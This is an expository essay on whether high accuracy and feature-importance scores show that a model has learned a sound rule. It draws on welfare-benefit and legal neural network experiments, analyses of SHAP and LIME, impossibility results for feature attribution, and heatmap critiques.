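| Training data | Ordinary test (type A) | Single-failure test (type B) | Age and gender | Patient type and distance |
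|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 type A | 98.97% | 72.39% | 52.14% | 50.05% |
| 2,400 type B | 96.13% | 90.51% | 86.40% | 85.77% |
| 50,000 type A | 99.80% | 80.98% | 60.22% | 64.44% |
| 50,000 type B | 99.64% | 98.53% | 98.51% | 97.17% |

The network trained on 50,000 type A claims was wrong about one ordinary claim in 500. But its accuracy on the age and gender test was 60.22%, hardly better than the 57.5% it would have got by refusing every claim. If it approved all the eligible people in that test, it also approved about 69% of those below pensionable age. On the same assumption, it approved about 71% of the claimants who lived at the wrong distance. Networks with more hidden layers scored a few points higher on some of these tests but had the same fault.

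The type B networks did far better on the dedicated tests but slightly worse on the ordinary test. Someone choosing between type A and type B training by accuracy on the ordinary test would pick type A at either size and get the network with the less sound rule.

Steging and colleagues published the range of every feature, so we can repeat Bench-Capon's count without assuming even chances. A random claimant has paid at least four of five contributions with probability 6/32, is the patient's spouse with probability 1/2, is in the country with probability 1/2, and has less than £3,000 with probability about 3/10. All four conditions are true of only 1.4% of random claimants. A network that knew these four conditions and nothing about age or distance would score about 99.77% on type A data. The networks trained on 50,000 type A claims scored between 99.78% and 99.80%. These scores are almost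 no evidence that the networks had learned anything about age or distance.

The same arithmetic shows why the networks learned so little about the age and distance conditions. Among 2,400 type A claims, only one or two fail only the age condition, and about one fails only the distance condition. Among 50,000, roughly 29 fail only the age condition and 22 only the distance condition. A type B set of 2,400 contains 200 of each. This explains how a network trained on 2,400 type B claims could score 86.4% on age and gender when one trained on twenty times as many type A claims scored 60.22%.

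A further experiment shows that these networks could learn the two conditions. When Steging and colleagues reduced the benefit to the age and distance conditions and removed the noise, networks trained on type A data scored between 97% and 100% on both dedicated tests. With only two conditions, thousands of the 50,000 training claims fail only because of age. Noise does not seem to have been the main obstacle in the full experiment, since the type B networks there coped with 52 noise features.

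In *Arguments, Rules and Cases in Law*, Steging, Renooij and colleagues describe other kinds of learning program that also missed conditions in this benefit. One program produced explicit logical rules that were reportedly highly accurate but never mentioned the contributions. Another, which searched for associations between features, had particular difficulty with distance and patient type. A third did much better after an expert explained why six claims it had misclassified should have been decided the other way. Its rules were then correct except for a slightly inaccurate distance.

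### What SHAP and LIME revealed

Bench-Capon made an early attempt to measure feature importance by reversing the network, so that it took the decision as input and produced the features as output. He then ranked the features by how far each output was from a neutral 0.5. The top twelve included ten of the twelve relevant features, but two noise features ranked above gender. Distance and patient type were missing because an eligible person can have any value of either, as long as the combination is right.

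SHAP and LIME are much more capable, and Steging and colleagues applied both to their replicated networks. They ranked the features by averaging SHAP scores over 500 type A claims. They also examined 120 individual LIME explanations, ten for each combination of network and training set, and found nothing that contradicted the SHAP results.

For the network trained on 2,400 type A claims, the ranking put most of the relevant features near the top, even though there were 52 noise features. But gender and patient type were not in the top twenty, and distance scored no higher than the noise. A reader who knew the six conditions would have seen from the ranking that something was wrong.

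With 50,000 type A claims, this warning largely disappeared. Patient type and distance now scored high, and the noise features scored lower than before. In the talk *Responsible AI*, Steging (2022) counted eleven of the twelve relevant features as having high impact, all except gender. Gender's low score seemed excusable because it matters for so few claimants. The network had 99.8% accuracy and apparently the right features, but it still approved most of the people who should have been rejected because of their age or distance.

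The network had learned that patient type and distance were relevant, but not how to combine them. The extra data raised its score on the dedicated distance test from 50% to 64%, so the higher importance scores did reflect a real improvement. But its decisions moved much less than its importance scores towards what a reader would expect from a sound network.

One individual explanation concerns an 84-year-old woman who had paid four of her five contributions, had £1,569 and lived 74 miles from the hospital where her husband was an out-patient. She was eligible, and the network approved her. The unpaid contribution counted against her, as it should. Gender, patient type and distance had little effect. Gender was irrelevant at her age, but distance was one of the six conditions she had to meet. This single explanation therefore hinted at the fault that the average ranking did not show.

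### How far the conclusion reaches

This evidence supports Steging and colleagues' conclusion about accuracy and importance if "correct importance" is taken in its loosest sense, that the right features rank highest. They checked whether the relevant features stood out from the noise, but did not compare the network's scores with the scores each feature would have under the true rule.

SHAP can be applied to a written rule as easily as to a network, so the network's scores could have been compared with the true rule's. That comparison might have shown that patient type or distance had the wrong score. The experiment therefore does not show that a network could match the true rule's scores exactly and still be unsound. It does cover the check that most users can make, since someone who doesn't know the rule cannot compute its scores.

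Gender is a difficulty even for the loose version because it stayed low in the ranking. Strictly, the network had only eleven of the twelve right features near the top. Steging and colleagues reasonably excuse this because gender matters only between the ages of 60 and 64. By a rough count, changing the claimant's gender would reverse the correct decision in about fifteen of the 500 claims. A sound network should therefore give gender a low average score. A network that ignored gender completely would do the same, so the low score in this experiment doesn't show which kind of network it was.

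The choice of claims for the SHAP analysis also favoured the flawed network. On average, a sample of 500 type A claims contains fewer than one that is ineligible because of age alone or distance alone. SHAP also runs the network on altered versions of the claims, but its scores are still averages over claims whose eligibility hardly ever depends on these two conditions. Scores from the dedicated test sets might have been different. But to build those sets, the researchers had to know which conditions to test, and once they knew that, they could have counted the network's wrong decisions instead.

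### Dutch tort law

The tort law experiment that Steging and colleagues ran in 2021 uses a real statute, and all ten features are relevant, whereas the benefit is fictional and its data contain a great deal of noise. To owe compensation under the statute, a person must have committed an unlawful act that can be imputed to them and that caused damage. There are exceptions, for example if the act was justified, or if the person broke a statutory duty that was not meant to prevent that kind of damage.

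An act can be imputed to someone if it was their fault, or if they are answerable for its cause under the law or common opinion. If none of these three grounds holds, the act cannot be imputed to them. Of the 1,024 possible cases, only sixteen meet every other condition but fail this one.

Those sixteen are easy to miss in training. The smaller training sets had 500 cases, half with a duty to pay and half without, and on average only about four would have failed on imputability alone. In an ordinary test with the same balance, such cases make up less than 1% of the total, so a network can get all of them wrong and still score over 99%.

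The dedicated test for imputability combined the sixteen cases with the 112 in which there is a duty to pay. The network with three hidden layers scored 91.45% on it, only about four percentage points more than the 87.5% it would have scored by finding a duty to pay every time. Steging also reported the correlation between the network's answers and the correct ones, which was only 0.26 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

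Steging and colleagues report an error rate of 87.5% for the sixteen non-imputable cases, but an accuracy of 91.45% would mean errors in about eleven of them, or 68%. On either figure, the network usually ignored imputability. It handled the separate condition of unlawfulness better, though not perfectly.

The tort law result extends the finding about accuracy to a real legal rule. The finding about feature importance is still limited to the welfare networks, the only ones the SHAP and LIME study covered.

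### Hunter's objection

Dan Hunter, a legal scholar then at Cambridge, thought that experiments on invented cases were a poor use of neural networks. His example in *Commercialising Legal Neural Networks* (1996) is a rule that anyone caught driving while drunk loses their licence. A researcher can generate any number of cases from the rule and train a network on them, but the network will at best imitate a rule the researcher already had. An ordinary program could apply the rule more efficiently and also explain its decisions. Hunter named Bench-Capon among the researchers who relied entirely on hypothetical cases.

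In 1999 he repeated the criticism, although he thought Bench-Capon's study had the most appropriate method of those he discussed. He thought the study was hardly about legal neural networks, since its network only modelled, or failed to model, a rule that someone had already written.

This is hard to dispute as advice to someone building a product. Steging and colleagues accept that when the rule is fully known, a system that applies it directly would do better than their networks. But Bench-Capon needed a known rule for a different purpose, to test whether high accuracy meant that the network had learned it, and he found that it did not. Bart Verheij, who co-wrote the replication, replied that Hunter had missed the importance of this result for law. Verheij took it to show that the patterns in a set of decisions do not determine the rules that produced them.

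Verheij also agreed with Hunter that the welfare experiment has nothing corresponding to how real law changes with circumstances, how courts set landmark precedents, or how judges weigh values against each other. Hunter doubted that written doctrine explains much of what courts do. He wanted networks trained on large numbers of ordinary lower-court decisions to predict how judges actually decide, biases included. A network that departs from the statute in the same way as the judges would serve that purpose, but it would still be a bad guide to what the judges ought to decide.

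The result may also depend on how the researchers generated the claims. Steging and colleagues regard type A data as more realistic because so little of it is controlled. Bench-Capon suspected that type B data are more realistic, because people tend to apply for a benefit only if they have some chance of getting it. Real ineligible claims may therefore fail narrowly and on only one or two conditions, as in type B data. The artificial data also include toddlers, who would rarely apply for a pensioner's benefit. If Bench-Capon was right, training on real claims would often produce a sounder rule than training on type A data did. He did not think his argument was conclusive, because it depends on claimants understanding the conditions. An office that does not know its own rule cannot tell which kind of data it has.

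### Testing a rationale directly

Steging and colleagues turned their experiments into a general method with three steps. The first is to measure the system's accuracy in the usual way and continue only if it is good enough. The second is to use expert knowledge to design dedicated test sets, each aimed at one part of the rule. The third is to examine the system's individual outputs and overall score on those sets. The method works with any kind of model because it needs no access to the system's internals.

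This kind of testing requires someone who knows at least part of the rule. In the 2022 talk, Steging discussed fields where nobody can state the whole rule, and recommended testing the parts that are known. For example, a doctor may be sure that a certain drug is dangerous in pregnancy without having a complete theory of prescribing, and can test a model on that point. A model that fails has an unsound rule, but one that passes may still be wrong about conditions the doctor didn't think of.

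A follow-up study, *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2023), added a fourth step, retraining the system on data designed to correct the faults the tests found. The study applied this method to the right to a fair trial under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Legal experts had already broken the article down into 32 yes-or-no facts grouped under five issues. In this model, a court finds a violation only if all five issues support that finding. The researchers generated 5,000 cases, trained a network on them, and repeated the process 100 times.

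They measured performance by the same kind of correlation, multiplied by 100. The network scored 99.49 on ordinary cases and at least 99.8 on the tests for three of the issues, but only 93.09 and 94.94 on the tests for the two most complicated issues. SHAP showed that it used all 32 facts. This network also used every relevant feature without fully learning the rule, though it came much closer than the welfare networks trained on type A data.

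In the fourth step, the researchers generated new training cases in which every non-violation failed on exactly one issue. The two weak scores rose to 98.34 and 99.08, and the score on ordinary cases rose slightly to 99.90. Learning a sounder rule therefore does not always lower accuracy on ordinary cases, although training on such data had lowered it slightly in the welfare experiments.

Real legal data are rarely so clean, so the researchers varied the number of training cases from 10 to 40,000, and in separate experiments reversed some of the facts or marked them as unknown. The specially designed data helped most when there were few cases, as is usual in law. They still helped on ordinary cases until about 30% of the facts were wrong, and at every tested level of missing facts except 100%.

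These results still come from generated cases. A researcher who knows all five issues can generate enough cases that fail on only one issue to train the network, but someone with a few hundred real judgments can only search them for such cases and may find none. The researchers acknowledge that they knew the full rule, and that reversing facts at random is only one way to imitate the inconsistency of real records.

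### Puzzles for language models

Language models need a different approach because researchers usually do not control their training data and a model may already have seen the questions in a published test. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2025), in *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models*, wrote a program that generates new puzzles with known answers. Each puzzle states that witnesses should be believed unless someone testifies that they are lying. In a simple example, Alice says that the train is late and Bob says that Alice is lying. Nobody accuses Bob, so the model should not believe Alice.

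If a third witness accuses Bob, Alice becomes believable again. In a single chain like this, the answer is "yes" for an odd number of witnesses and "no" for an even number. Chains can also branch. Suppose Bob and Charlie both accuse Alice, and Dan accuses Charlie. Dan's testimony discredits Charlie's, but no one discredits Bob's, so the answer is "no".

The test covered seven models from 2024, all since overtaken by much stronger ones. On single chains of up to 25 witnesses, OpenAI's GPT-4o was right 72% of the time. It usually did well when the number of witnesses was odd and badly when it was even, except in the simplest case of two. In other words, it tended to believe the first witness, which gives the right answer for every odd-numbered chain. If the test had contained only odd-numbered chains, GPT-4o would have appeared to reason well.

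The branching puzzles had the opposite imbalance. The correct answer was "yes" in fewer than 9% of them, so a program that always answered "no" would have scored 91%. GPT-4o scored 52%, and the best of the six models that took the full test scored 87%. In the puzzle with Bob, Charlie and Dan, GPT-4o followed the accusations from Alice through Charlie to Dan, left Bob out of its conclusion, and answered "yes". It answered correctly when given the same statements in reverse order, although the order doesn't affect who should be believed.

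OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model designed for reasoning, solved all 75 of the single chains it received and 91.6% of 262 branching puzzles that at least one of two other models had got wrong. Some of its answers to the single chains used the odd-even pattern as a justification. This shortcut is legitimate there because counting the witnesses always gives the right answer for a single chain, but not always for a branching one. If Bob and Charlie both accuse Alice and nobody accuses either of them, there are three witnesses, but the answer is "no". Only the branching puzzles can therefore distinguish a model that counts from one that works out who has been discredited. Even on those puzzles, the benchmark scores only the final yes or no, and the researchers read the models' reasoning only in selected examples.

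## What importance scores leave undetermined

Steging and colleagues did not compare their networks' importance scores with those of the true rule, but for a rule with two yes-or-no features, the comparison can be done by hand. In the benefits office, the correct rule (which requires both documents) and the lax rule (which accepts either one) have exactly the same global SHAP importance for each document.

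### Scores for two documents

SHAP scores are Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. In a model, the features are the players. The calculation needs a value function, *v*, which gives a number for every set of features. For SHAP, *v*(S) is the model's expected output when the features in the set S have their actual values and the others are unknown. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give the score of feature *i*, out of *n* features, as:

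φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> ( |S|! (*n* − |S| − 1)! / *n*! ) × ( *v*(S ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(S) )

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature *i*, and |S| is the number of features in the set. The second bracket is the change in the expected output when someone reveals feature *i* after the features in S. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly those features come before *i*. Two features have only two orders, so the formula shrinks to:

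φ<sub>1</sub> = ½ ( *v*(1) − *v*(none) ) + ½ ( *v*(1, 2) − *v*(2) )

An output of 1 means "pay" and 0 means "refuse". As before, 49.5% of claimants have both documents, 49.5% have neither, 0.5% have only proof of address, and 0.5% have only proof of income, so each document is held by half of all claimants. When only one document is known, a common version of SHAP fills in the other from the files as if the two were unrelated.

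For a claimant who has both documents, the expected output under the regulations starts at 0.495, the share of all claims that qualify. Proof of address raises it to 0.5, because the claimant still has an even chance of lacking proof of income. Proof of income then raises it to 1. The increases are the same if proof of income comes first, so each document adds 0.005 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, an average of 0.2525.

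Under the lax rule, the expected output starts at 0.505. Whichever document comes first raises it to 1, and the second adds nothing, so each document averages 0.2475. One rule makes the second document essential and the other makes it superfluous, but averaging over the orders removes nearly all of that difference. These are the scores for all four kinds of claimant, with address before income:

| Documents held | Both required | Either suffices |
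|---|---|---|
| Both | +0.2525, +0.2525 | +0.2475, +0.2475 |
| Neither | −0.2475, −0.2475 | −0.2525, −0.2525 |
| Address only | +0.0025, −0.4975 | +0.4975, −0.0025 |
| Income only | −0.4975, +0.0025 | −0.0025, +0.4975 |

The global importance of proof of address is the average size of its scores. Under the correct rule, this is 0.495 × 0.2525 + 0.495 × 0.2475 + 0.005 × 0.0025 + 0.005 × 0.4975 = 0.25. The lax rule gives the same four sizes with the same two weights, so the average is also 0.25. Proof of income has a global importance of 0.25 under both rules too.

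The exact match depends on the symmetry of the invented files. If 60% of claimants had each document, independently of the other, each document's importance would be 0.288 under the correct rule and 0.192 under the lax one. But the documents would still tie for first place under both rules, and an auditor could use the two figures only if they knew which one the correct rule should produce.

### Ten rules with one set of scores

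Now suppose all four kinds of claimant are equally common. An "exactly one" rule pays people who have a single document, and a "both or neither" rule pays everyone else, so the two rules disagree about every claimant. Under either rule, the expected output starts at 0.5. Learning whether the claimant has one document leaves it at 0.5, because the answer still depends on the other. Learning about the other then moves it up or down by 0.5. Averaged over both orders, each document scores +0.25 or −0.25 for every claimant, so the global importance of both documents is 0.25 under both rules.

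Of the sixteen possible rules for two yes-or-no features, two ignore both features, four use only one, and ten use both. When all inputs are equally common, each of those ten rules gives both features a global importance of 0.25. The scores show which features a rule uses, but not how it combines them. The patient-distance condition in Bench-Capon's benefit, which accepts short distances for in-patients and long ones for out-patients, is an example of a "both or neither" pattern.

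Exact local scores for every possible input would determine the decision rule, because the scores for each input add up to the model's output. But computing them requires running the model on all those inputs, and the outputs alone determine the rule. With 64 yes-or-no features, as many as Bench-Capon's networks had, there are about 18 quintillion possible inputs.

In practice people look at a sample, and a random sample of 100 of the office's claims has a 37% chance of including nobody with exactly one document. In such a sample, no score under the lax rule would differ from the score under the correct rule by more than 0.005.

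Even a complete set of importance scores would not determine which procedure a model uses. SHAP uses only a model's outputs, so two models with the same outputs get the same scores however they compute them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of importance methods, calls this property implementation invariance. The clerk who refuses people for bad reasons would have the same scores as a colleague who makes the same decisions by following the regulations. Two networks that compute the same rule by different procedures would also have identical scores.

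### Disagreement without error

Sarpong and Commey also explain why two importance methods can give different scores for one prediction without either being wrong. Every method depends on choices that its users rarely see. One is the value function, which defines what it means for a feature to be unknown. Others are the reference case a method compares with the actual one, the path between the two, the range of altered inputs that count as nearby, and the quantity passed back through a network's layers. In their survey, they conclude that no method is free of such assumptions, and they propose a checklist for reporting them.

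The office's files show how much the value function can matter. The calculation above treated the two documents as unrelated, but 99% of the people with proof of address also have proof of income. Another version of SHAP accounts for this link. Under the correct rule, learning that someone has proof of address then raises the expected output from 0.495 to 0.99, compared with 0.5 in the calculation above.

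For a claimant who has only proof of address, the score for address then changes from 0.0025 to 0.2475, and the score for the missing proof of income changes from −0.4975 to −0.7425. The original version measures how the model responds when the documents vary separately, while the version with the link measures what an observer should expect on learning each fact. As Sarpong and Commey note, the two give the same values only if the features are independent. Switching versions does not help identify the lax model, because its global scores under the second version are about 0.252, the same as the correct rule's.

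### The impossibility theorems

A reader might hope that an importance score at least settles simpler questions, such as whether a higher income would improve someone's chance of a loan. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for a large class of methods it need not. Their theorems cover methods with two properties:

- A method is complete if the scores for a case add up to the model's output for that case minus its average output over a set of comparison cases.
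- A method is linear if, whenever a model simply adds up separate functions of single features, each feature's score is the one it would get if its own function were the whole model.

SHAP has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's sensitivity to each feature along a path from a reference input to the actual one.

The proof constructs models that behave differently near a case but give a feature the same score there. Suppose two lenders' models use only income, and both give an applicant who earns £30,000 an output of 0.6, but around that income one model's output rises with income and the other's falls. Linearity reduces the problem to a model with one feature, and completeness then requires income's score to be 0.6 minus the model's average output. That average also depends on applicants with very different incomes, so the proof can change it by changing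 the outputs for those people, without affecting outputs near £30,000. If it brings both averages to 0.4, both models give income a score of +0.2, even though a slightly higher income would help the applicant with one lender and hurt them with the other.

The same construction works for any pair of behaviours near the case and any score. Bilodeau and colleagues apply this to a user who must decide from the scores alone which of two behaviours a model has. For each behaviour, they take the user's lowest chance of recognising it across all models that have it. These two chances can never add up to more than 1, the total the user would get by tossing a coin.

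The result applies to finding out how a model responds to small changes in a case. This includes recourse (advising people how to change a decision) and checking whether a model reacts to a feature it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. The result assumes that the features can take a range of values and that the class of possible models includes the constructed ones, as it does for neural networks of reasonable size. It does not apply to the case of two yes-or-no documents, or when the user knows that the model is linear.

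Worst cases may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at typical ones. For a simple family of one-feature formulas with a randomly chosen coefficient, they proved that the sign of the score gives the wrong direction between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, moved one feature of a test case up and down by as much as 10% of its range, and checked whether the scores predicted how the model's output changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On the five tabular datasets, simpler methods, such as LIME or the slope of the model's output at the test case, sometimes did much better. On the three image datasets, no method clearly beat chance.

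They advise stating the question precisely and then querying the model directly. Suppose a model's output can change no faster than its input, and someone wants to know whether shifting one feature by up to 0.05 can move the output by 0.01. By their formula, five random queries would detect this at least 92% of the time and would never raise a false alarm. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features, they estimate that a detection rate above 90% would take about 20,000 queries.

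### Explanations that guarantee the answer

Some researchers have replaced scores with sets of features. An abductive explanation is a set of features whose values guarantee the model's output, whatever the other features are, and every feature in the set is needed for that guarantee. Under the office's regulations, paying a claimant who has both documents has one such explanation, which consists of both documents. Under the lax rule, it has two, proof of address alone and proof of income alone. These explanations therefore reveal the lax rule's fault for the most ordinary kind of successful claim, where the SHAP scores of the two rules differ by only 0.005.

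The drawback is that a guarantee must hold for every possible input. Fast methods can find an abductive explanation for some models, such as decision trees, but the problem is computationally hard for others. For complex models, Létoffé and colleagues check the guarantee only against a sample of cases. If the sample comes from the office's files, the original difficulty returns. A hundred random claims have a 61% chance of including nobody with proof of address alone, and proof of address would then appear to guarantee payment even under the correct rule.

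### A deciding feature with a score of zero

In *Explainability is Not a Game* (2024), João Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang use abductive explanations to criticize SHAP itself. They imagine a college that predicts how many extracurricular activities each student will take up. The model predicts one activity for every honours student. For other students, it predicts four for arts students from non-urban households, seven for arts students from urban households, and none for humanities or sciences students.

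For an honours student from an urban household who studies sciences, the prediction is one. Honours status guarantees that prediction by itself, and no change in household or subject could alter it. The only abductive explanation is therefore honours status. To find its SHAP score, treat all twelve combinations of features as equally common and follow the expected number of activities as someone reveals the facts. Three features have six possible orders:

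| Known before honours status | Orders | Expected activities before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 17/12 | 1 | −5/12 |
| Urban household | 1 | 5/3 | 1 | −2/3 |
| Sciences | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | +1/2 |
| Both | 2 | 1/2 | 1 | +1/2 |

Counting each change once for every order gives −10/12 − 8/12 + 6/12 + 12/12, which is zero. The urban household, which made no difference to the prediction, scores about +0.08, and studying sciences scores −0.5.

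Marques-Silva and Huang then changed the predictions for non-honours arts students from four and seven to two and three. The predictions for honours students stayed the same, but the score for honours status rose from zero to about 0.28, the largest of the three scores. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) gives a smaller example with two yes-or-no features, in which the feature that decides the prediction scores zero and the other scores 0.25.

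Whether this is a defect depends on what a zero is supposed to mean. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) separates several meanings that people often confuse. A zero could mean that the feature never affects the model's output, or that it doesn't affect the output near a particular case. It could mean that the feature is statistically unrelated to the outcome, either by itself or once the other features are known. It could also mean that the best possible model would be just as accurate without the feature, or that changing the feature in the world would have no effect on the outcome.

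A feature can be important in one of these senses but not in another, even in very simple cases. Under the "exactly one" rule with equally common inputs, knowing only whether a claimant has proof of address doesn't help predict whether the claim succeeds, but it settles the outcome for anyone who also knows whether the claimant has proof of income. In the benefits office, ignoring proof of income lowers accuracy by only half a percentage point, so proof of income hardly matters by that measure. If nobody ever brought exactly one document, its importance by that measure would be zero, although the regulations would still require proof of income.

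Raskutti and colleagues also prove that some of the meanings coincide under certain conditions. For example, if an experimenter assigns a feature at random, the feature is statistically unrelated to the outcome exactly when it has no causal effect on it. Honours status affects the output under every one of their meanings, so the honours student's zero fits none of them. The score is zero only because increases and decreases cancelled out.

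### Replies and repairs

Defenders of SHAP can answer that its scores divide up the difference between a prediction and the average, and do so correctly for the honours student. Learning her honours status raises the expected prediction in some orders of revealing the features and lowers it in others, and these changes cancel out. The dispute is over whether people will understand a zero this way, not over the arithmetic. Marques-Silva and Huang think people will take it to mean that honours status did not matter, and the published descriptions of SHAP scores they cite do interpret zero as no contribution.

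Another reply is that the examples may be unusual. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) acknowledges two possible criticisms of the early examples, that they might come from a small number of special cases and that they treat class labels as numbers. The second does not affect the college example, where the output is a count. On the first, Marques-Silva and Huang report that they searched every yes-or-no rule with four yes-or-no features and found at least one milder problem of the kinds they looked for in more than 99% of them. None showed the extreme pattern in the college example, where every relevant feature scores zero and every irrelevant feature has a nonzero score. Létoffé and colleagues have since described models with smoothly varying outputs in which a deciding feature scores zero.

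The milder problems are more open to dispute. Under the office's regulations, missing proof of income guarantees refusal, so a claimant with only proof of address is refused. Proof of address is irrelevant by the critics' definition, but it has a SHAP score of +0.0025, or +0.125 if all four kinds of claimant are equally common. Someone could reasonably say that the document counted in the claimant's favour, though not enough.

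Interpretation methods also have practical defences. *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, a post from the newsletter Mindful Modeler, reports that in its author's experience, different methods usually gave a fairly coherent picture of a model. Létoffé and colleagues quote a defence based on discoveries made with SHAP and more than 34,000 citations, and reply that popularity cannot establish rigour. NeurIPS did not accept one of the critical papers, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), whose acknowledgments disclose this and recommend reading the public reviews.

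Despite the word "refutation", the critics no longer want to abandon Shapley values. In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) argue for keeping them with a different value function, preferably one that gives a set of features the value 1 if it guarantees the output and 0 otherwise. The honours student's status then scores 1, and her household and subject score 0. A milder change, proposed in *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (2024), uses the probability that the prediction stays the same. On 112 cases from six small decision trees, Létoffé and colleagues found that ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one 43 times, while the milder change never did. They warn that it can still mislead when the model's output is yes or no.

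The stricter scores take more computation. For some kinds of model, ordinary SHAP scores can be computed exactly and quickly, but computing the stricter ones is NP-hard, so a fast exact method is unlikely to exist. The tool nuSHAP therefore estimates them from samples. Létoffé and colleagues compared its top five features with SHAP's on eleven datasets, using a measure that runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. They describe the results as essentially uncorrelated. That is true of handwritten digits, where the average was 0.0, but not of a classic dataset of iris flowers, where it was 0.84.

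The corrected scores also fail to distinguish the two rules in the benefits office example. The regulations require both documents, so for a claimant who has both, each document gets half the credit. For the same claimant, the lax rule would accept either document alone, and the formula again gives each half the credit. Averaged over all claims, each document scores 0.5 under both rules. Corrected scores are a better guide to whether a feature mattered to a prediction, but they still combine each feature's separate contributions into one number, which loses the difference between requiring both documents and accepting either.

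### Interaction scores

Interaction scores keep some of what that averaging removes. For two features, the Shapley interaction index, which dates from 1997, is:

*v*(1, 2) − *v*(1) − *v*(2) + *v*(none)

This score measures how much more the second document adds when the first is known than when it is not. For a claimant with both documents, the correct rule gives 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.495, or +0.495. The lax rule gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.505, or −0.495. A positive score means that each document depends on the other for its effect, and a negative score means that each can replace the other. A single ordinary claim is therefore enough to tell the two rules apart.

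Averaging the interaction scores can hide the difference between rules. If an analyst averages the sizes of the scores over all claims, as SHAP users do with importance, both rules come to about 0.49. Averaging the signed scores instead gives +0.49 for one rule and −0.49 for the other. But for "exactly one" and "both or neither", with equally common inputs, the signed average is zero and the average size is 0.5 under each rule, so only the scores for individual claimants distinguish them.

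The number of scores also grows quickly. A model with 64 features has 2,016 pairs and 41,664 groups of three, and a rule with six conditions, like Bench-Capon's, can involve interactions among more than three features. Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026), in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, note that computing even ordinary Shapley values exactly requires 2<sup>*d*</sup> terms for *d* features, unless the model's structure allows shortcuts, as a decision tree's does. Without such a structure, analysts estimate the values from a limited number of feature sets.

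Interactions also make ordinary scores less accurate. *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) compared the scores from five importance methods with the true contributions in 2,000 artificial models built from known formulas. All five methods got worse as the formulas included more features and more complicated interactions. SHAP did best, and on models trained with four real datasets its errors were small, often at least a hundred times smaller than those of the other methods.

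This is good evidence that SHAP scores can describe a model correctly, but the test checks interactions only loosely. When two features contribute jointly, it compares their joint contribution with the sum of their separate scores. For the two documents, completeness makes that sum right under both the correct rule and the lax one. SHAP would therefore pass the test for both models, but a reader of its global scores still could not tell which model used which rule.

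### Choosing between equally accurate models

A developer often has several models with nearly the same accuracy, known as a Rashomon set, and may hope that importance scores will show which one to use. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, argue that this works only if people evaluate explanations properly. A common method compares each explanation with an ideal one, usually by the order and signs of the features. Suppose one model weights two features at 0.7 and 0.3, and another at 0.5 and 0.3. An explanation that ranks the first feature above the second, with both positive, gets a perfect score for either model, so this method misses the difference in their weights.

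Their alternative, AXE, tests whether the features that an explanation ranks highest can predict the model's output. For each case, it finds the real cases most similar in those features and checks whether the model gave them the same output. SHAP and LIME create artificial inputs, and a known way to disguise a discriminatory model is to make it stop discriminating on those inputs. SHAP or LIME then report harmless features, but those features do not predict what the model does to real people. AXE resists this deception because it uses only real cases, and it detected the deception every time in their tests.

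Importance scores can therefore help a developer choose between models that use different features, for example when only one of them uses a person's race. They are much less useful when the models use the same features differently. In the benefits office, proof of address alone predicts the output of each model, the correct one and the lax one, for 99.5% of claimants, so AXE would give an explanation that ranks address first the same mark for both.

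Rawal and colleagues also hold that an explanation should not depend on how a model treats inputs unlike the real data. This protects AXE from deception. But if the office's files contained no one-document claims, the correct and lax models would behave identically on every real case, so by this principle they should have the same explanation. The difference would matter as soon as somebody made a claim with only one document, and a developer would need a dedicated test set to find it beforehand.

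## Image models that look in the right place for the wrong property

In the benefits office, someone who learns that a model uses proof of income knows what information the model took from the file. This is harder to tell with images, because the features are pixels, and the same pixels show a grey metal cube's colour, shape, size and material. A model can depend on exactly the pixels a person would choose and still respond to the wrong property of the object.

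### What a heatmap leaves out

A heatmap gives every position in an image an importance score and displays the scores as colours. A model receives a photograph of 128 by 128 pixels as 49,152 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The simplest heatmap, a saliency map, measures how much a slight change to each number would change the model's score for a label. Grad-CAM, another common method, does a similar calculation on a late layer of the network. Its maps are coarser because each cell in that layer summarises a larger patch of the image. LIME and SHAP can also produce heatmaps, by altering or covering patches of the image.

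Researchers then often merge the three colour scores at each pixel into one, which keeps the location but discards any information about colour. Shape and texture are relations between many pixels, so no single pixel's score can express them. Covering the grey cube removes both its colour and its shape, so it can't show which of the two matters. That requires changing one while keeping the other, for example by painting the cube red.

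Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, compares two heatmaps of a photograph of a Siberian husky. One marks the evidence for the label "husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute", yet they look essentially the same. Both could be accurate, since a network can score both labels using the same part of the picture. Rudin accepts that heatmaps can show which parts of an image a classifier ignores, but says that knowing where it looks does not tell the user "what it is doing with that part of the ...". She also criticises researchers for publishing only the map for the correct label, because a reader who saw only the husky map might think it explained the answer. One photograph cannot show how often this happens, but anyone with a heatmap can make the same comparison.

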